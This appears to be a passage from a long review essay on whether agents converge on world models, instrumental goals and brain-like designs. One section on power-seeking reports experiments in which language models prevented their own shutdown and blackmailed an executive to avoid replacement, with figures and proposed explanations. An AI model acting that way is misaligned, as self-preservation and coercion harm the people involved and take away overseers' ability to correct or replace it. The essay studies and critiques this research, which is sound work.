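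*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that covers every agent that can stay within some acceptable set of conditions. An observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently in response to what it senses. For a thermostat, "heating on" might count as a belief that the room is between 19°C and 22°C. But the beliefs may be trivial, and another observer could attribute different ones to the same thermostat. The theorem is more general than the original because it requires so little of a model.

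### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a stronger result for a narrower problem. Suppose a car's cruise control adds 200 newtons of thrust for every kilometre per hour the car is below its target speed. On a hill that requires an extra 1,000 newtons, the car settles 5 kilometres per hour below the target, because the controller adds thrust only when the car is too slow.

An integrator removes this error. It adds up the shortfall over time and increases the thrust in proportion to the total, so the thrust keeps growing until the shortfall is zero. The total then stays constant, like the slope of the hill. If *d* is the disturbance, *x* the stored total and *e* the shortfall, then

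d*d*/d*t* = 0 and d*x*/d*t* = *e*.

When *e* is zero, both equations are the same, so the controller contains a copy of the rule that governs the disturbance. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls at a fixed frequency, the controller would need an oscillator with that frequency.

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved in 1976 that if a linear system's controller removes the error completely, and keeps doing so when the system's properties change slightly, it must use feedback and contain a copy of the disturbance's dynamics. Wonham's *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (2018) gives a version for any system with a finite number of states.

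The principle also explains a case of convergence. *E. coli* swims towards food by changing how often it tumbles. When the concentration of an attractive chemical rises everywhere, the bacterium soon returns to its old rate of tumbling. Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues (2000) showed that a leading model of the biochemistry contains an integrator, and argued that a system needs one to adapt this precisely under varied conditions. Engineers had already used integrators for decades, so the feature arose separately in bacteria and in engineering, and there is a proof of why both need it.

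An integrator represents only that a disturbance is constant, though, and contains no information about hills or chemicals. A controller that can tolerate small errors may not need an integrator. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) find one assumption of the principle's abstract version hard to motivate. They show that an observer can interpret the controller as having beliefs about its environment, but these beliefs change over time without depending on what the controller observes. Wonham himself says that the principle captures only a primitive kind of intelligence and leaves learning and problem-solving open.

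### Causal models and changing environments

A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing its needle down doesn't cause one. A forecaster who has learned only the correlation will forecast badly after someone moves the needle. A forecaster who knows that air pressure affects both the needle and the weather can allow for the tampering.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned a causal model if it can make good decisions after a large enough range of changes to its environment. A causal model describes which variables affect which others, and how strongly. The paper measures how good decisions are by regret, the expected utility that an agent loses compared with the best possible agent.

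The proof recovers the model by finding the points at which the agent's decisions change. For example, suppose a gardener bets each morning on whether a flower bed will get wet. She knows the probability of rain, *p*, but has never told anyone. She also knows that a neighbour will cover the bed on a random fraction *q* of days, but not which days. The bed gets wet with probability (1 − *q*)*p*, so her best bet changes from wet to dry when this falls below one half. If she switches at *q* = 0.375, an observer can infer that *p* = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. Similarly, the proof uses the agent's reactions to changes in several variables to work out how those variables affect each other.

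If the agent is optimal, this method recovers the exact causal model in almost every environment the theorem covers. If the agent has small regret, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the regret, and the model may miss weak causal links.

The agent has to cope with changes to every relevant variable, which no existing agent is known to do. The theorem still applies if the agent knows what has changed, which makes its task easier. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables it is deciding about, as when someone bets on the weather. Richens and Everitt expect the proof to extend to other decisions.

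### World models and long goals

A second theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), covers an agent that has to achieve many different goals in the same environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the largest number of sub-goals in any sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ for goals up to depth *n* if its chance of achieving each one is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

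The agent's model can be recovered by giving it goals with two alternatives. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a hatch 70% of the time. A robot will pull the lever ten times, but must first predict whether the hatch will open at most *r* times or more than *r* times. It succeeds if its prediction is correct. A perfect robot chooses "more than" when *r* is 6 and "at most" when *r* is 7. An observer can calculate from this switch that the hatch opens with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pulls, a switch between *r* = 69 and *r* = 70 narrows the range to between about 0.694 and 0.704.

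An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place, which makes the estimate less precise. If *P* is the true probability of some change of state and *P̂* is the recovered estimate, then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

The table shows this limit on the error for an event with a probability of 0.5.

| Greatest goal depth | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
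|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.071 |

An agent with a δ of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. But if it maintains that relative success rate on goals with 1,001 sub-goals, its choices must still contain a fairly accurate model.

The limit is less useful for rare events. With a depth of 101 and a δ of 0.1, the error for an event with a 1% probability could be up to 1.5 percentage points. The theorem therefore doesn't require the agent to distinguish such an event from one that never happens.

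An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes may not need a model. To choose between two levers, it needs to know which is more likely to work, but not how likely either is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent always chooses perfectly, its choices don't usefully narrow down what the probabilities could be.

They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents with more training could achieve longer goals, and the average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition, but the method still worked, so it may apply more widely than the proof guarantees. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the environment or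 act partly at random.

An agent can succeed at many goals in one environment without all the causal knowledge that the earlier theorem requires. If two things always change together, the agent may be able to achieve every goal without learning which causes the other. It needs to know this once something intervenes on one of them, as when the child pushed the barometer's needle.

### What the agent's model may look like

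In these theorems, an agent "contains" a model if someone could calculate the model from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say that the agent might not use the model to plan. A table that listed a good action for every goal and every history would meet the condition, although it would have no separate part that represented the world. Two agents could also encode the same probabilities in very different patterns, so the theorem doesn't imply representational alignment.

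The theorem also takes the list of states as given. It shows that successful agents must agree about how likely one state is to follow another, but not that they would divide the world into those states on their own. It therefore doesn't settle whether different minds arrive at the same concepts, which Kulveit and Hadshar questioned.

The theorem by Richens and colleagues implies that animals that succeed at many long goals must have a world model, but it doesn't explain why selection favoured animals that pursue such goals. Social and ecological explanations address that question. Richens and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that their result could also explain why animals evolved abilities such as imagination and social understanding, without special pressures from social life or an uncertain food supply. The theorem also implies much less about the many animals that manage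 with a narrow range of goals.

### Goals that help with other goals

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with other goals. In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and keep their goals unchanged, unless their designers prevented it. Nick Bostrom developed the argument in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. A system whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to prove theorems could both benefit from more computing power, and neither can continue its work if someone switches it off.

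Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) formalised part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Suppose an agent can take one of two paths. The first leads to a single outcome, and the second lets it choose among three others. If the values of the four outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the second path leads to the best one with probability 3/4. With *k* outcomes on the first path and *m* others on the second, the probability is *m*/(*k* + *m*).

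This calculation ignores delay. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the second path takes long enough that its outcomes lose a third of their value, the probability falls to 1/2.

Their theorem holds even if the values aren't independent and random. With any four different values, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them to the outcomes, and in 18 of these the highest is on the second path. More generally, if one action leads to copies of all the outcomes another leads to, plus others, then at least as many assignments of value favour the first action as the second. Turner and colleagues define power as the average ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and show that in many environments the actions that most goals favour also keep more power.

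*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) applies the same idea to helping others. It proposes that an artificial agent could help them, without knowing what they want, by giving them more choices. It also stresses that the theorem concerns most goals and guarantees nothing about any particular agent.

The theorem applies to agents that always make the best choice for their goals, in environments with a finite number of states. It also treats every way of assigning values to those states alike. Neither condition describes how developers build AI systems.

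### How much follows from keeping options open

Keeping options open is much milder than taking over the world. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that Turner and colleagues suggest, without much argument, that their results extend to agents that accumulate resources at others' expense. A student who chooses a broad degree has more power in the theorem's sense but takes nothing from anyone. To extend the results that far, one would have to show that disempowering people is among the best ways for an agent to keep its options open.

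Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, also starts with an agent whose desires are randomly drawn, and calculates which choices it would tend to make. He finds that it tends to prefer choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more options later. He finds no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the argument gives at best weak support for expecting a catastrophe.

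*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that power is an instrumental goal for a wide range of agents, but proves that no instrumental goal, including power, can rank all the options an agent might face. For example, one job may offer more money and another more free time, and which is more useful depends on what the person wants. The usefulness of power is a better guide to how an agent will behave if the agent has a chance of nearly absolute power, because an agent that could do almost anything could achieve almost any goal.

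An agent may also want power only a little. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that states seek power but don't destroy every rival, perhaps partly because they care somewhat about people elsewhere. In the example with two paths, suppose again that values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the second path also harms people. If every agent counts this harm as a loss of 0.25, the share that takes the second path falls from 75% to about 50%. If the loss is 0.5, the share falls to about 27%.

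Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational agent would preserve its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that it need not, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal and so isn't failing to pursue it. But a planning agent can foresee the effects of abandoning a goal, and if it judges every action by its current goals, it will usually rank that action low. For predicting behaviour, whether training produces agents that plan this way matters more than whether abandoning a goal would be irrational.

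### Goals that come from training

A more serious objection is that developers shape an AI system's goals rather than drawing them at random. They choose the data and the rewards, and reject systems that behave badly. If training reliably gave agents a strong aversion to harming people, most of the assignments of value in Turner's theorem would be irrelevant.

Defenders have two replies. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that similar results hold for many agents that don't choose optimally, provided that changing some setting can redirect them towards many different outcomes. The second reply is that many goals can fit the rewards an agent received in training but differ in situations that never came up. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) proved that, if training selects at random among the goals that fit, an agent facing shutdown in a new situation is likely to avoid it.

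The second reply narrows the random draw of goals but doesn't remove it. Among the goals that fit, training favours some over others, perhaps because they are simpler or closer to what the system learned earlier. Nobody knows how this affects an agent's attitude to shutdown. The proof gives reason to worry about situations that training didn't cover, but we can't use it to estimate a probability for a real system.

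The fear of death in separate animal lineages is weak evidence that a system trained for something other than survival would want to survive. Nearly all animals avoid death, but natural selection rewards survival directly, at least until an animal has reproduced. An animal can therefore fear predators without working out that death would interfere with its plans.

### Experiments on trained models

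Video games provide some evidence that survival is useful even to agents that aren't rewarded for it. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), notes that avoiding death in Atari games helps both to finish the game and to satisfy curiosity. Yuri Burda and colleagues had tested curiosity alone in 54 environments, ignoring the games' scores and rewarding agents only for reaching situations the agents couldn't yet predict. In some games, the agents learned to keep their characters alive because death sent them back to the familiar beginning. However, they were preserving a character in the game rather than themselves.

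Experiments with language models are more realistic but harder to interpret. In 2025, the research group Palisade gave models a series of simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when it was instructed to allow the shutdown.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suspected that the models were trying to follow conflicting instructions, since the prompt also asked them to finish the problems. They repeated the test but told the models that the shutdown took priority, and the resistance disappeared. Palisade later found that several other models sometimes interfered even when told not to, and that the wording of the prompt greatly affected the results. A drive that depends so much on wording isn't much like the stable goal that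 Omohundro and Bostrom described.

Anthropic's Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models in fictional companies. In one test, a model with access to email learned that an executive who was having an affair planned to replace it. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers designed the situation to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so these figures don't indicate how often models would do this in ordinary use.

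In one variation of the experiment, many models still resorted to blackmail after being told that the replacement would share their goal. An agent that wanted to survive only to achieve its goal would have had little reason to resist. The models may not have believed what they were told, or they may have blackmailed because they had learned from human writing how a threatened AI behaves.

Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of such writing by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters on different mixtures of text. Adding documents about AI systems that behave badly made the models choose harmful actions more often in test questions about what an AI would do. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 9%. Further training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The models were small and mostly answered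 questions rather than acting, so the study can't show that stories caused the blackmail in Anthropic's tests.

The two explanations make different predictions. If self-preservation is instrumental, a model should resist shutdown when this would stop it from completing a task, but not when another system can complete the task equally well. If the model is imitating stories, its resistance should depend more on how closely the situation resembles those stories. Researchers could vary these two factors separately in models trained with and without stories about AI, and check that each model treats what it has been told about its replacement as true.

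## Predicting artificial agents whose limits differ from those of brains

Most of what we know about intelligence comes from animals, which share limits that a machine may not have. To predict what an artificial agent will be like, we need to know which of those limits it shares and how strongly they constrain it.

### Griffiths's three limits

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that three limits explain much of what is distinctive about human thought. People have one lifetime to learn in, one brain to compute with, and no way to copy that brain's contents into another. The limits also make each other worse. For example, someone who lacks computing power can't borrow another person's brain.

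A human lifetime provides less than a million hours of experience, and to survive, people must learn some things, such as how to recognise a tiger, from few examples. They therefore need good inductive biases, which are influences other than data on what a learner concludes. Machines can often use more data instead. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on about 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths compares to over 5,000 years of continuous speech. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, 90 times as many.

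Machines can't always get more data than people can. A program can play Go against itself millions of times, but cosmologists have only one universe to observe, and a new user may abandon an assistant that takes months to learn her habits. Griffiths expects machines to learn more like people when data are scarce.

Machines can also gain experience in parallel and pool it, but pooling takes communication. In ordinary distributed training, all the machines exchange updates after every step. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) notes that bandwidth, which can be negligible in small training runs, becomes a dominant constraint in large ones. It tested DiLoCo, a method in which separate groups of computers each train their own copy of a model for many steps and then average the changes. DiLoCo cut communication more than 100-fold and still did better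 than ordinary training. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) cites versions that cut communication up to 500-fold, in models of up to 10 billion parameters.

At two bytes per parameter, a model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes and takes 16 seconds to send over a link of 10 gigabits per second. If a training step takes 5 seconds, islands that synchronise after every step spend most of their time waiting, but islands that synchronise every 500 steps wait only 16 seconds for about every 42 minutes of training. The islands also have to start from the same weights, because averaging two networks that learned separately usually produces a network that performs much worse than either.

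The second limit, computation, leads people to break problems into parts. The fastest human methods for solving a Rubik's cube use subgoals, such as finishing one side, and take around 50 moves, although the shortest solution never takes more than 20. Griffiths concludes that subgoals result from limited computation, and that a system with enough computation could plan the whole solution.

A machine with enough hardware could in principle do without subgoals, but Rubik's Cube is a poor example. Griffiths describes its shortest solutions as stored in a gigantic lookup table. The cube has about 43 quintillion positions, so a table with one byte for each would fill 43 million one-terabyte drives. A well-known program by Herbert Kociemba uses a subgoal instead. It first brings the cube to one of a smaller set of positions and then solves it from there. Extra hardware lets a machine handle larger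 problems without subgoals, but some problems are too large for any hardware, and adding hardware also increases the communication between its parts.

Griffiths attributes language, teaching and the gradual accumulation of culture to the third limit, limited communication. A machine can copy everything it has learned to another machine. Sending the 675 billion parameters of Mistral Large 3 over the same link would take nine minutes at one byte per parameter. Each copy still needs its own hardware to run, and it has the same blind spots as the original, so the copies' opinions aren't independent.

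### Direct transfer between language models

Sharing what an agent has just read is harder than copying its weights. As a language model reads, it stores numbers about each token in a key-value cache and uses them to process later tokens. An agent can send this cache to another agent instead of writing a message.

*Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Three agents each read at least 40,000 tokens and reported to a fourth. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the cache takes up 144 kibibytes per token, or nearly 18 gigabytes for all three agents. The full caches left the fourth agent too little room to write an answer on any of the tasks.

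The team therefore gave the receiver's question to the senders, who passed on only the quarter of their tokens most relevant to it. Compared with written reports, this raised accuracy from 41% to 55% and cut the median time from 612 seconds to 192, with 50 tasks running at once. When the senders kept only one token in 16, replacing the real question with an unrelated one lowered accuracy from 46% to 23%.

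The agents no longer had to do the slow work of writing, but they still had to select what to send. Their messages also resembled excerpts more than transferred thoughts, because nearly everything in them stood for words in the source. Rossi and colleagues calculate that sending the identity numbers of those words would shrink the messages a further 75-fold. Some of the gain may therefore come from quoting instead of summarising.

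Copies of one model can use each other's caches directly, but according to *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), different models generally need some form of translation. In *Think Before You Speak* (2026), replacing a model's cache with another model's reduced its accuracy to roughly chance in all but one pairing. With the translator in Rossi, Raghunath and Wu's *Latent Cache Flow* (2026), however, models with different information communicated 8.5 times faster than they could in text.

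Griffiths expects AI systems to need language and teaching only if they consist of separate agents that can't share their states. On this evidence, his argument applies best to copies of one model. He also says that a distant space probe with little power and a slow radio link would face all three human limits. Such a probe might resemble humans more than a data centre does.

### Similarities and gaps between brains and computers

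In *Evolution of Brains and Computers* (2022), Ricard Solé and Luís Seoane ask whether artificial minds could be truly alien or whether there are only a few ways to build a mind. Besides the wiring patterns that brains share with chips, they list similarities such as the threshold unit, which responds when the weighted sum of its inputs is large enough. Both brains and artificial networks use such units, but Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled the artificial version on neurons. Gene networks are better evidence of convergence, because genes often switch on at a threshold too, through a different molecular mechanism.

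Another similarity between artificial networks and brains emerged without anyone designing it. David Sussillo and Omri Barak (2013) trained networks with feedback loops to remember recent inputs. The networks stored each memory as a stable pattern of activity, and nearby activity returned to that pattern. Unstable points between the patterns steered activity towards one memory or another. Similar structures help to explain recordings from brains during decisions.

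Solé and Seoane also listed six human abilities that they thought AI largely lacked: language, mental time travel, understanding other minds, morality, using the environment as an extension of the mind, and social learning. They argued that larger networks would not be enough to close this gap, and that AI might need bodies, social interaction and evolution.

Large language models quickly filled part of the gap. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, say that the region of rich conversation between people and machines was largely empty before then. The models needed neither bodies nor Darwinian evolution, but they learned language from human writing. They therefore show that a machine can acquire language by copying it, but provide little evidence about whether machines would develop it independently.

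*Cognition spaces* maps existing systems in three ways, covering living systems without neurons, systems with neurons alongside artificial agents, and pairings of people with AI. The second map has axes for computational complexity, interaction and agency. Artificial systems cluster at high computation and low agency, with a large gap between them and animals. Let *J* be how far a system is expected to stay from breakdown over some period, and let π be its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. Agency is then

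*A* = |∂*J*/∂π|,

which measures how much the system's choices affect its own survival.

A chess program that its owner can restore from a backup has almost no agency by this definition, however well it plans. Copying makes a machine's survival independent of its behaviour, so the gap partly follows from the definition. If the owner deleted the backups, the program's agency would rise without any change in the program.

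A region on such a map may be empty because the design is impossible, because it is possible but does worse than its rivals, or because no search has reached it. Solé and colleagues attribute the gaps to evolutionary accidents, physical constraints and limits of design, but they also write that the empty regions among systems without neurons are merely unrealised. The maps can't show which explanation is right. They give only relative positions, so a wide gap on the page need not be a large difference in reality. Finding out why a region is empty requires proving that nothing can fill it or building something that does.

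### Wheels and flight

The absence of wheeled animals shows how hard it is to interpret a gap in what evolution has produced. Wheels can save a lot of energy. The engineer S. S. Wilson calculated in 1973 that a cyclist uses about a fifth as much energy per kilometre as a walker.

Wheels may be impossible for animals because blood vessels and nerves would twist in a freely turning joint. Bacteria swim with a flagellum that turns freely, so this obstacle applies only to larger bodies. Wheels may also not have evolved because a partly formed wheel is useless.

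Or wheels may be a poor design where there are no roads. Pulling a wheel of radius *r* and weight *W* over a step of height *h* by its axle takes a horizontal force of

*W*√(2*rh* − *h*²) / (*r* − *h*).

Pulling a wheel over a step half as high as its radius takes a horizontal force at the axle of 1.7 times the wheel's weight. If the step is as high as the radius, no horizontal force at the axle is enough. The historian Richard Bulliet has argued that people across much of the Middle East, who already had the wheel, gave up carts for centuries because pack camels were more economical. Engineers can also build roads, so a design that fails in nature may succeed in surroundings made for it. AI developers similarly choose the surroundings in which their systems run.

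Evolution and engineers have both achieved flight. *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019), by AI Impacts, listed 32 problems, from jumping to storing energy, on which to compare evolution and engineering. AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, hoped to learn from these problems how AI might compare with evolved intelligence. It planned to ask, for example, how long engineers take to go from matching evolution's best design to doubling its performance. Its index lists only one finished problem, the energy efficiency of flight, with twelve case studies.

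| Flyer | Mass × distance per unit of energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per unit of energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 240 |
| Model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic | 0.086–0.16 | 32 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered drone | 111.7 | 1,490 |

Which flier is most efficient depends on the measure. The butterfly flies over a thousand times as far per kilojoule as the albatross, but the albatross scores about ten times higher when the measure also includes the mass moved. Neither measure accounts for speed, which is a large part of a 747's purpose.

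AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) found that the albatross was two to eight times as efficient as the best machine when the score included mass. That result changed in 2022, when AI Impacts added the Zephyr and concluded that "engineers beat evolution" on this measure.

That conclusion depends on a mistake in AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022), which divides the distance of a 1,500-hour flight by the energy in a single battery charge. Airbus' *High-altitude flight powered by the sun* explains that the drone recharges from sunlight so that it can fly at night. If the battery emptied once a night for 62 nights, the score would fall from 111.7 to about 1.8, within the albatross's range of scores, and counting the solar power used by day would lower it further. Treating sunlight as free, as AI Impacts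 treats the wind that carries the albatross, would mean that the drone used no energy, so its efficiency would have no meaningful value.

The comparison is therefore a poor guide to AI. It doesn't address how quickly engineers overtake evolution, and AI Impacts calls the results weak evidence even about flight. The designs do show at most a partial similarity between evolved and engineered solutions. Birds and aeroplanes both get lift from wings, but a bird's wings also push it forward, while an aeroplane uses separate engines for that. Even the shared use of wings is not fully independent, because early aircraft designers studied birds.

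### A procedure for making predictions

These cases suggest six steps for predicting a feature of an artificial agent from animals or existing machines.

1. Name the limit that would produce the feature. "Efficiency" is too vague, as the mistaken explanation of the ichthyosaur's shape showed.
2. Classify the limit as mathematical, physical or local to one substrate.
3. Estimate its price for the agent in question. As the examples of cheaper bits and faster signals showed, two agents under the same limit may need different designs.
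4. Check how strongly training, competition or developers would select for the feature, and whether its first, weak version would help.
5. Count the independent cases, leaving out those that result from shared ancestry or borrowing.
6. Choose a level of description that is specific enough to be wrong and no more detailed than the evidence supports.

The last step often turns one prediction into two, with different grades.

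### Division into partly autonomous parts

The first prediction is that very large agents will divide into parts that partly run themselves. It rests on a physical limit, signal delay, and a hardware limit, bandwidth. Light in an optical fibre takes about 10 milliseconds to travel to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away and back, and a processor can take millions of steps in that time. Any large agent whose parts work quickly would therefore lose a lot of computation by making them wait, and developers have a strong reason to avoid idle hardware.

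Several cases appear independent. An octopus's arms control much of their own movement, and ants forage without central control. In DiLoCo, islands of devices train alone for hundreds of steps at a time. The agents that shared Wikipedia articles divided the reading because their memory was limited, not because they were far apart, and sending everything to one agent removed the benefit.

*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) lists autonomy at several scales among five design principles of living things. A newt's kidney tubule normally has a ring of eight to ten cells. When experimenters made the cells larger, fewer of them formed the same tube, and a single giant cell could form one by bending around itself. Nothing had to direct each cell separately. Pezzulo and Levin want engineers to adopt these principles, so systems built on their advice would not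 be independent cases of convergence.

There is strong evidence that parts of a very large, fast agent will act for many steps without input from the rest. The evidence that these parts will have their own goals is weak, since DiLoCo's islands all train copies of one model for the same purpose. The first claim would be doubtful if a fast system spread across distant sites worked as well as a divided one even when every part had to wait for a central decision at each step. The second would gain support if the parts of divided systems regularly came to pursue conflicting aims without anyone training them to.

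### Fast and slow control

A second prediction is that agents will combine fast reactions with slower planning. Better plans usually take more computation, so any agent with finite hardware must trade plan quality against speed, but the harm from a delay depends on how quickly its surroundings change. In *Think Before You Speak*, a model that waited for a written hint from another model took between 384 and 1,469 milliseconds to begin its answer, depending on the size of the other model. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 44 metres in the longer time, whereas the same delay does no harm to an agent that proves theorems.

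Faster chips won't necessarily remove the need for two layers. Developers can use the extra speed to make the planner faster, or to run a larger planner that makes better plans but takes as long as the old one. If they keep choosing the larger planner, planning will stay too slow for emergencies.

Layered control arose separately in animals and industrial control systems, although some roboticists borrowed it from insects. It has to be described carefully, because almost any complicated system has a fast process and a slow one. For example, *Evolution of Brains and Computers* describes two learning loops in the prefrontal cortex. The slow loop learns general kinds of situation, and the fast loop identifies the current situation without changing any connections. Both loops are part of learning, so they don't support a prediction about reflexes.

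A more specific prediction is that the agent will have a controller that can respond before the planner finishes and that the planner can redirect. The evidence is strong for robots and vehicles that must both plan far ahead and handle sudden disturbances, but weak for agents that can take their time. A fair test would compare this layered design with a single planner running at full speed, using robots with the same hardware and the same mixture of long routes and unexpected shoves. If the single planner repeatedly did as well, the prediction would fail for that kind of robot.

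### Something like sleep

The prediction that artificial agents will need something like sleep is the weakest of the three. Sleep may help animals save energy, repair cells and strengthen memories, among other things. The need for cell repair is a local limit that chips don't have. But machines that keep learning in the same connections do face a conflict between learning new things and keeping old ones, and replaying old experiences is one way to reduce it.

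Replay doesn't require sleep, however. Mice replay recent walks through a maze in reverse, which Solé and Seoane describe as an elegant way to credit earlier steps for a later reward. David Foster and Matthew Wilson (2006) recorded reverse replay in awake rats. DeepMind's Atari program also alternated between playing and replaying, without a long break.

Copying can also let an agent reorganise what it has learned without stopping work. One copy can keep working while another reorganises, and then they can swap, though this takes twice the hardware. Dolphins do something similar by sleeping with one half of the brain at a time, which lets them keep surfacing to breathe. An agent with a single computer and little power, such as Griffiths's space probe, is less able to do this.

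There are also fewer independent cases than there appear to be. Mammals, insects and jellyfish all have sleep-like states, but may have inherited them from a common ancestor.

There is moderate support for the claim that agents with limited memory that learn from a continuous stream of experience will have a separate process for consolidating what they learn. An agent that learned this way for years and kept its old skills without such a process would be evidence against this claim. Support is weak for the stronger claim that the whole agent will have to stop working while it consolidates, except for isolated agents with fixed hardware, such as a probe on a long mission. If such a probe learned throughout its mission without regular pauses and did as well as one that paused, the stronger claim would fail for these agents too.
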